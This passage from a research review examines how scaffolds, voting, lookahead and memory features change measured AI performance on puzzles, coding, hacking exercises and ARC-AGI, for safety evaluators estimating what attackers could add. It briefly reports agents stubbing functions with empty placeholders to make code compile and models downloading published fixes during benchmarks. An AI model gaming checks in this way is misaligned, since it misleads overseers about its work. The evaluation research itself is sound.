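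Discarding bad replies helped because they tended to come with confused reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding them also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

People supplied much of the plan. They put the strategy in the prompt, decided what counted as a step and wrote the code that read the replies. Supplying the strategy helped only a little, since models usually propose the same one when asked. Dividing the task into steps helped more. By the paper's cost formula, the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each call had to handle 10,000 moves at 99.9 percent accuracy per move, because two long answers would rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the correct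 move at every step, so they could measure error rates in advance and choose the model and the voting rule accordingly. Someone attacking an unfamiliar network would not know the correct steps beforehand.

The paper distinguishes *insight*, coming up with a plan, from *execution*, carrying it out, and its result concerns only execution. In a preliminary experiment, models also decided how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, and the paper calls the results promising.

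Asking for one move at a time is not enough by itself for reliable performance. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make each move through a tool that returned the new position. The models collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often looped. This evidence is weak because it comes from single runs. One notable difference from the million-step system is that each prompt contained the full history of moves, including mistakes.

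*Planning with Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the chance of an error rises with each planning step when irrelevant text accumulates in the context, but stays constant when the context holds only what the step needs. In the paper's experiments, specially trained transformers solved an average of 92 percent of Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 15 disks. Most failures came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and these disappeared when the arithmetic was handled separately.

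### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

The Tower of Hanoi suits voting unusually well because no move is much harder than the rest. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied one-step calls and the same voting rule to Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few a model was wrong more than half the time. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates.

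| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One step per call | With voting | With lookahead (LEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model always failed at 15 pieces and nearly always succeeded at 16, probably because the 15-piece puzzle contains a step the model usually gets wrong and the 16-piece puzzle doesn't. An evaluator who tested only the 15-piece puzzle would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve the harder 16-piece one.

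LEAD first collects several separate answers to the same step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, the model plays out eight moves from the current position and from the one before, and LEAD then takes a vote on the step in question. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to trouble. LEAD misses an error that the model makes in the same way every time, because the answers agree. Different models tend to have different hard steps, however, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models could help.

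### Answers without written reasoning

Models also differ in how much they can do without writing out intermediate steps, and these differences needn't come from greater depth. For example, based on the depth figures that Sheffield and colleagues report, OpenAI's Astra can perform at most twice as many operations in sequence as GPT-4, so much of its skill at mental mathematics probably comes from training that makes better use of its layers.

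Some experimenters put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to N, between a problem and the answer. The extra tokens give the model more parallel computation but no more layers. A row of dots didn't help an older model, but newer models have done better on mathematics with such filler. The extra computation may explain the improvement, or a prompt promising "extra space" may make the model treat the problem as one it should get right. Describing the same filler as a distraction would help distinguish these explanations.

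A theorem about depth sets an upper limit on performance that may be far above what a model currently achieves. Evaluators need to measure performance without written reasoning again for each model, even when the architecture has barely changed.

### Half a million lines of code

Puzzles don't test whether agents can sustain long, messy work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which they did. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. He had Claude agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies working at once. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

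The agents wrote 690 million tokens. If only one token in a million had been a fatal error, the chance of a flawless run would have been about 1 in 10^300. The project succeeded because the scaffold found and corrected errors. One agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so that reasoning couldn't sway them. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through. Finally, the new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some platforms.

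Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried the process on three files before running it on the other 1,445, and watched the output for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, some of them got code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions each time. Before merging the result, he confirmed that the tests were running.

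The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. The existing checks had missed at least two of them. One came from a line of code that ran in test builds but was missing from the released program. The other came from a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't neutral. But he describes the failures in detail, and Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code to support Sumner's claim that it runs on the new version.

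Few tasks come with a complete working example and a million checks. A cyberattack offers some feedback, since a login either works or doesn't, but a wrong move may alert the defenders and end the attempt. To judge how much a better scaffold would probably help, evaluators can learn more from how a task reveals errors and whether an agent can undo them than from the task's length.

### What an evaluator can infer

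If a model fails because it lacks sequential steps, storage or accurate arithmetic, scaffolding can probably remove the failure, and attackers can easily provide all three. Scaffolding can also remove random errors when the task splits into steps and the scaffold can compare answers.

An evaluator can find out whether a failure is of this kind by replaying the failed step, say 50 times, with only the information it requires. If the model is right more than half the time, voting will usually fix the problem. If it is right only occasionally, repeated attempts will still work when the attacker can recognise a success. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, more votes won't help, but lookahead or a different model might, as GPT-5.2's jump from 0 to 100 percent at 15 pieces shows.

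Very few failures are permanent on theoretical grounds. No scaffold lets an agent do what no computer can do, such as decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Nor can an agent finish a calculation too large for any available hardware. Trying all 2^128 keys of a sound cipher would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. Even when theory rules out a method, an attacker may still be able to reach the same goal another way, such as by stealing the key.

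The theorems do not address most causes of failure in a realistic test, such as a model not knowing enough chemistry, not thinking of a workable plan or not noticing that its approach is failing. If an agent fails a simulated attack because it never considers the relevant flaw, no result about circuits or Turing machines shows whether a better prompt would have led the agent to consider it, so the evaluator has to try one.

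## How much has scaffolding added to released models?

To measure what a scaffold adds, researchers keep a model's weights fixed, change the software around it and run the same tasks again. Many published comparisons also change something else, such as the model, the list of tasks or the grading. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of 13 coding agents, notes that earlier researchers ran different agents on different models, so it is unclear whether the agent or the model caused a difference in results. When the model stayed the same, the effect of a new scaffold ranged from a loss of almost ten points to a gain of eighty.

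### GPT-4 in METR's agents

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured the effects of scaffolding and *post-training* separately. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions. METR first ran successive versions of GPT-4, from the raw model to OpenAI's June 2023 update, in the same basic agent. It then kept the June version and improved the agent.

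The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. In some, the agent had to repair a faulty server, build a small web service or train an image classifier. Others were science questions or rough numerical estimates. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by that point.

| GPT-4 version | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Basic loop with a command line and Python | 5% ± 2 |
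| June 2023 update | Basic loop with a command line and Python | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 update | METR's tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

METR's improved agent had reworked prompts and could browse the web, edit files and look at images. At every step, the agent drafted eight possible actions, and a *reward model* (a second model that scores actions) picked one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings, so choosing actions involved some training, although the model that proposed them stayed the same.

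OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work, about a year of scaffold development, added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If we treat the two error margins as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR concluded that evaluators should make sure a model has had competent post-training before they test it and, more tentatively, that a dramatic improvement after that is hard to achieve.

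The figure for post-training is probably too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and it kept some task families only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved something in them. This selection tends to exaggerate differences between agents of that period. The figure for scaffolding may be too low, because question-answering tasks carried about 60 percent of the weight, few tasks concerned dangerous abilities, and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain", and the record on software bugs suggests it was right.

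### Software bugs

*SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the bug-fixing test, reported that GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent of the tasks. Within ten months, other people had built much better scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a later one called CodeR.

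The early scaffold relied on *retrieval*, in which a search program finds files that look relevant and pastes them into the prompt. In a plain retrieval scaffold, the model writes its fix in one go, without running the code or seeing a test fail. Much of the tenfold gain therefore came from letting GPT-4 work the way a programmer does. OpenAI concluded that developers should consider what outsiders might add to a model and keep testing it for as long as its abilities might change.

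The same OpenAI post shows how a score can double when neither the model nor the scaffold changes. Using Agentless, the best open scaffold at the time, GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software developers check a sample of the original tasks, discarded 68.3 percent of the sample for vague descriptions, unfair tests and other faults, and selected 500 tasks from the rest. Anyone who compares an old score on the full set with a new one on SWE-bench Verified will credit the scaffold with points that came from better tasks.

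In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. They gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, and it solved about 33 percent. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62.2 percent on the same benchmark.

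Pimpale and colleagues say that the best scaffolds use more computation on each task than theirs, for example by producing several fixes and choosing one. They also build in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. The 29-point gap therefore reflects more computation and knowledge of the benchmark as well as better design. An attacker can buy more computation, but may know much less about an unfamiliar target than the scaffolds' designers knew about SWE-bench.

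Epoch AI says that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit that claim, but better models have also raised scores a great deal. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported that an agent with about 100 lines of code scored 65 percent, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached in the most elaborate public scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 54 percent for simple scaffolds by January 2026.

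All these scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning models have seen some of the material in training. Contamination can raise a model's score in every scaffold, so it probably distorts the difference between two scaffolds less than it distorts the scores themselves.

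### Hacking exercises

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level, each with a hidden string to find. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reports solving 81 of 85 exercises, or 95 percent. Earlier results were 29 percent from Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.0, 40 percent from the benchmark's creators with GPT-4, and 72 percent from EnIGMA, a scaffold with special interactive tools.

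These results differ in more than their scaffolds. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent combined GPT-4o with a second OpenAI model, o1-preview, which did the planning. They also left out 15 exercises, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 85 percent of the rest, and its gap to the new record is 10 points rather than 23. Nobody reran Gemini 1.0 in the new scaffold, so the 95 percent doesn't show how much DeepMind's evaluators had missed.

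The paper also contains results for GPT-4o alone, all on the same 85 exercises:

| Scaffold around GPT-4o | Attempts allowed | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 26 |
| Original | 10 | 43 |
| Improved | 5 | 79 |

Extra attempts with the original scaffold raised the number of exercises solved by 17. The improved scaffold then raised it by another 36 with half as many attempts. Turtayev and colleagues spent weeks making the improvements and published them four months after OpenAI released that version of GPT-4o.

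The original scaffold allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five actions and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the string but had no turns left to submit it. The improved scaffold kept the whole history, allowed 30 turns, enforced a valid command format and had more software preinstalled. It also had the model write down its reasoning before each action.

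When Turtayev and colleagues removed one improvement at a time, the number of solved exercises fell from 81 to between 73 and 79. Removing the enforced format caused the largest drop. The individual losses are small compared with the overall gain, which suggests that the improvements partly substitute for one another, as Davidson and colleagues suspected in their survey of enhancements.

Some of the exercises may have been in the models' training data. To check, Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit answers without solving the exercises, and it got nine right. They think seven of those were just easy. Nine correct answers can't explain a gain of 36, but Turtayev and colleagues say the check did not settle their doubts.

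### Reproducing scientific papers

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent, a generic agent that the benchmark's team had built to compare models on equal terms. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team confirmed a score of 78 percent.

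The team then raised the score to 95 percent by correcting the grading. In eight tasks, the automatic grader had rejected answers that the team judged correct, some because of tiny rounding differences. The team also removed a ninth task, which nobody could complete because the original data was no longer online. The scaffold accounts for 36 points of the 53-point rise, and the grading for 17.

The grading errors went largely unnoticed while the best agents scored around 20 percent, because few agents got far enough to run into them. As agents improve, faulty grading probably causes a growing share of their remaining failures. An evaluator who sees a strong agent fail the last few tasks should therefore read its answers before attributing the failures to the model.

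The effect of Claude Code varied widely between models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1. An evaluator who used only that scaffold would have concluded that the newer model needed less caution.

The team doesn't know why the results differ. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back a stronger one. If tuning is the reason, part of the 36-point difference came from training that took effect only in the right scaffold. For safety testing, the reason matters less than how easy the change was, since an outsider only had to switch to an existing product.

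### ARC-AGI puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few solved examples. ARC Prize (2025) verified that a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent within weeks of the model's release. The scaffold is a *refinement loop*, which proposes a solution, checks it against the solved examples and uses any errors to improve it. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

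ARC Prize describes current scaffolds of this kind as specific to one domain. Poetiq's advantage didn't last long. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 percent on the same benchmark in July 2026.

The largest differences have been on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two settings, retained reasoning and summaries, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepts such settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every API user can use them.

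GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from similar features when each scaffold ran at its best setting. ARC Prize also tested other levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's memory features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
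| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The same change of scaffold adds 36 points at one setting and 80 at another. With the provider's features, even a model that reasons very little nearly reaches the maximum score, so the gain depends mostly on how badly the model does in the standard scaffold. A single figure for the gain can therefore be misleading without the settings for both runs.

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested one explanation for why memory matters so much in these games, using short artificial tasks in which an agent needs a fact from much earlier. A small OpenAI model always succeeded when it could read the whole history. When the scaffold dropped old text, the model still succeeded in all 200 tasks that let it look the fact up again, but in only 15 of the 200 that didn't. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to work out the rules for itself, so if the scaffold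 discards them, the agent has nowhere to look them up.

Lencevicius then investigated why ARC Prize's two scaffolds produced different scores, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, where the difference was 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them recovered about 27 points, or 43 percent of the difference. Adding a sentence to the prompt that invited the model to write down anything worth remembering raised the recovery to 54 points, or 86 percent. Sending the model its own earlier reasoning closed the whole gap even without that sentence. Each figure rests on one run per game, so the exact shares could easily change, but they suggest that a single sentence in a prompt can provide much of the benefit of a provider's special memory features.

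NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent, using Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. ARC Prize had given Opus 5 an official score of 30.2 percent. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, adds that the private games are much harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the leaderboard and 13.3 percent on the public games. If the same ratio held for Opus 5, it would have scored about 50 percent on the public games without AVO, and the gain from AVO would be around 50 points instead of 70. This estimate is crude because it relies on one other model.

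### Scaffolds that added nothing

Scaffolds don't necessarily improve with each new release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Every release ran the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

The share of tasks solved ranged from 23 to 39 percent across releases, with no significant trend (p = 0.231), and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Later releases had longer built-in instructions and called the model more often. One update increased token use by 52 percent, but the score stayed at 26 percent.

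Some of the variation in the scores is noise. Two runs of the same release on the same task gave different results 12.3 percent of the time. At that rate, the scores of 35 equally good releases would spread over about 10 points by chance, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues observed a spread of 16 points. This noise could easily hide a small upward trend.

The test also limited each task to ten minutes, which may have hurt later releases because they took more turns. Many updates had little to do with solving bugs, and one of the largest added support for other languages. The study is good evidence that months of ordinary product development may add nothing to a model's measured ability, but much weaker evidence about what a team could achieve if it tried to raise the score.

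A scaffold can also lower a model's performance. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models that had to write a missing piece of a program did better when they received the file and answered directly than when they worked as agents with ten steps. The agents did not get the contents of the file at the start, so they had to use steps to find them. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned for agent work, needed a limit of 75 steps to match the direct answers.

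METR's 2024 experiment had a similar result. METR ran GPT-4 in AutoGPT and in a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, two well-known open agents of the time. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop, even after METR had adapted them to its tests. Lencevicius cites a competitor in the ARC-AGI-3 contest who added one layer at a time to an existing agent and found that almost none of the layers improved on the starting version. An outsider who uses a popular scaffold may therefore end up with a weaker agent than the evaluator had.

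### Successes and baselines

The table collects the cases in which the model stayed fixed. Scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Before | After | Timing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's tasks | 30 | 38 | About a year of scaffold work | Tools, prompts and a choice among eight actions |
| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7 | 28.3 | Within ten months of the benchmark's publication | CodeR replaced simple retrieval |
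| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 62.2 | Within a year of the model's release | More computation and prompts written for the task |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 50 | 93 | Weeks | Full history, more turns, more software, fewer attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42 | 78 | About a week | Claude Code replaced a generic agent |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31 | 54 | Weeks | A refinement loop at 38 times the cost |
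| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3 | 38.3 | Both scores by July 2026 | Retained reasoning and summaries |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, SWE-bench Verified | 23 to 39 | No significant trend | A few months | 35 releases of one agent |

The list probably overstates what a typical new scaffold adds, because people rarely announce one that made no difference and leaderboards highlight the best of many entries. On 500 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the luckiest of 20 equally good scaffolds would score about 4 points above their average. Luck alone could therefore explain only a fairly small part of a 29-point gap. Tuning to the benchmark is a bigger concern, since developers can try many versions on the same public tasks and report only the one that worked.

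This bias matters for predicting the effect of an average scaffold, which evaluators should expect to be much smaller than the effects in the table. The best result is a better guide to what the most capable attackers could gain, since they can also choose among several scaffolds.

Selection is less of a problem in studies that fix their plans in advance. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his hypotheses before running three scaffolds with five recent models. GAIA consists of everyday research tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. On the harder tasks, the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 28 for Claude Opus 4.7.

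The difference of 28 leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so Starace can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the effect of how each scaffold organised the work. And even if the scaffolds were equally good, the best of three scores would usually be higher than the worst by chance. Still, differences of this size came from three fairly standard designs, none of which had won a long public competition.

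The gain depends heavily on the quality of the starting scaffold. GPT-4's early scaffold on SWE-bench couldn't test its own fixes, GPT-4o could see only its last five actions in the hacking exercises, and ARC Prize's scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. An evaluator can avoid faults like these by giving the model a full history, enough turns and the ability to run code, so the gains from fixing them are weak evidence of how much outsiders could add to a carefully built agent.

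When the starting scaffold was reasonable, the gains were smaller and less consistent. METR's work on GPT-4 raised its score by 8 points, which may have been chance, and its later comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own agents found no clear advantage. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 29 points over an agent with sensible tools and a budget of 2 million tokens, although part of this came from extra computation. Opus 4.1 scored higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, but CORE-Agent understated what Opus 4.5 could do by 36 points. A scaffold's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will get the best performance from the next one.

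## Do the gains from scaffolding shrink as models improve?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 29 points on SWE-bench Verified from a better scaffold. If such gains shrink with each generation of models, evaluators today can use a narrower safety margin and trust results from a plain scaffold more. Recent comparisons on programming tasks find only small average differences between competent scaffolds. The evidence from other tasks is mixed, and some of the apparent decline may come from benchmarks on which the best models have little room to improve.

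### What training can replace

Supporters of a plain scaffold expect training to take over much of what scaffolds do, such as telling a model to plan and check its work. A scaffold that repeats this help may then add only expense. But the gains could also grow, because a stronger model can make better use of some scaffolds. A store for notes helps little if the model writes poor notes, and a budget of 200 steps helps little if the model gives up after 20.

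*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in one experiment. The researchers built a scaffold with parts they could switch on and off, and ran it with three sizes of the open model family Nemotron-3. The table gives the change in the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, in percentage points. The last two rows compare runs that shortened old text, averaged over four ways of shortening it, with runs that ended when the context window was full.

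| Part added | 30 billion parameters | 120 billion | 550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written plan that the model keeps updating | +12 | −3 | −2 |
| File and search tools besides the command line | +15 | +2 | −4 |
| Shortening old text, 32,000-token window | +12 | +30 | +48 |
| Shortening old text, 128,000-token window | 0 | +4 | +6 |

The smallest model ended 69 percent of its runs before editing any file when it had no plan, and 28 percent when it had one. The largest model hardly ever stopped that early. Its plan mainly cut out repeated checking after a fix, which lowered the cost by about 30 percent.

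Extra tools made the largest Nemotron model slightly worse. It packed several operations into one command and solved 69.4 percent of the tasks with the command line alone, but solved 65.8 percent with the full set of tools, at twice the cost. With only the command line, the smallest model kept calling tools that didn't exist. Size doesn't explain everything, since Mistral-Medium-3.5, a model from another company, did about as well as the largest Nemotron with all the tools but lost 23 points without them.

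Managing a small context window helped larger models more. When the window had enough room, the largest model typically worked for more than 70 turns on a task and the smallest for about 40, so the largest lost more when a full window ended its run early. A careful evaluator wouldn't let runs end this way, and with the larger window the gain from managing it was only 6 points. But the problem would return on tasks long enough to fill the larger window.

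### A narrowing gap on software bugs

The best-known evidence for shrinking gains comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On SWE-bench, it compares the strongest model of each period in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest agent that used an outside scaffold. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold increased the average success rate by almost 40 percent. Historically, a new model in the simple agent did not match the previous generation's best agent. In the most recent results, for models released up to October 2025, the gap was narrowing.

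AISI says the convergence could come from saturation of the benchmark, or from the time builders need to develop scaffolds for a new model, so it doesn't conclude that scaffolds are losing their effect. If models come out faster than builders can adapt to them, the best scaffold for the newest model may not exist yet.

Saturation can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose a scaffold always multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by four. If a model solves a share p of the tasks without it, the share with it is

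4p / (1 + 3p)

| Score with the basic scaffold | Score with the better one | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 33% | 66% | 33 |
| 65% | 88% | 23 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |

The scaffold is equally good in every row, but the gain in points rises and then falls as the model improves. The second row is close to what happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So when the gain peaks and scores with and without the scaffold then converge, that is only weak evidence that scaffolding has become less useful, unless the tasks get harder as the models improve.

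### Plain loops against finished products

METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear advantage for either product. It used the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50 percent success rate. This measure has no ceiling at 100 percent, but it still requires tasks long enough to challenge the agent.

The products had features that METR's simple loop lacked. Claude Code can start sub-agents to search files or plan, and both products prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The list sometimes hurt performance. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better in Codex,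 though probably not by more than a factor of two. Near a capability threshold, even a somewhat smaller gain could matter.

These results show that the gap is small, but not that it is shrinking. METR had also tried Claude Code with two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and saw no major improvement then either.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs such as repairing builds and recovering data. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, then the tokens used per solved task.

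| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48%, 28,000 | 38%, 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50%, 841,000 | 46%, 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50%, 1,148,000 | 46%, 1,547,000 |

Pass rates differed by at most 8 points and token use by about 40 times, but neither figure is very reliable. In the paper's breakdown of failures, four of the six combinations have one or two fewer successes, which would widen the largest gap to 10 points. Goose's total for Qwen is about 750 tokens per turn, too few to include the conversation history that an agent normally sends with every call, so Goose probably counted tokens differently. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds.

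The most careful of these comparisons, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a scaffold with only a command line), and repeated many of the runs to measure how much scores change when the setup stays the same. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks it used, switching scaffolds typically changed 13 percent of outcomes. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13 percent, while switching models changed 26 percent.

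They also cut off internet access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix 71 percent of the time in early trials with access. Without this precaution, a scaffold could score higher just because it made the fix easier to find.

Four of the models also ran on a larger set of easier tasks. The table gives the difference in points between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, averaged over repeated runs.

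| Model | 45 hardest tasks | About 445 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 |

The gaps look smallest for Opus 5.5, by far the strongest of the four models. But with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. On the larger set, Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1 and 95.1 percent. That 2-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 1.4, though it may be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B had the widest gap, from 70.1 to 79.3 percent, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. In odds, the strongest model's gap is therefore nearly as large as the widest.

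The gap between Qwen3.8-27B's results in Claude Code and OpenCode probably arose because only Claude Code asked the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, 33 of which failed. An evaluator could find a fault like this in an afternoon by reading the logs.

Models may do well on public benchmarks in every scaffold because they have seen the answers. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided this problem by using 80 tasks drawn from private code and from programming contests held after the models' training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent in Anthropic's own agent software and 50.0 percent in deepagents, a scaffold that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent in OpenAI's software and 54.4 percent in deepagents. These scores are well below 100 percent, so saturation can't explain why the averages are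 so close. The test could still have missed a gap of several points.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for AI research tasks. It compares three models in Claude Code, in their makers' own scaffolds and in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order across scaffolds, and each model's best score out of three attempts changed by at most 0.035. The average over the three attempts changed by up to 0.055, for Kimi-K2.7-Code, so a scaffold may help partly by making results more consistent.

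All of these scaffolds are general products or sound, simple loops, so the comparisons provide little evidence of how much a scaffold built to excel at one kind of task can add. On the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 59.4 percent in Google's own Gemini CLI and 80.2 percent in a scaffold called TongAgents, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Leaderboard teams choose their own settings and budgets, so the scaffold's design may not account for all 21 points.

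Token budgets are hard to equalise even in a planned experiment. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, warns that Claude Code used 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens as the benchmark's own scaffold. A higher score with Claude Code might reflect the extra tokens.

### Everyday research questions

Starace's preregistered study of GAIA is the strongest evidence that gains do not shrink. He predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold. The study has 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three attempts at each, and three scaffolds:

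- ReAct, the simple loop.
- A three-role scaffold, in which the model plans, acts and then rates its own answer, and starts again if the rating is poor.
- A two-phase scaffold, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that a software fault spoiled. The last column compares only the three-role and two-phase scaffolds, which had the same tools.

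| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
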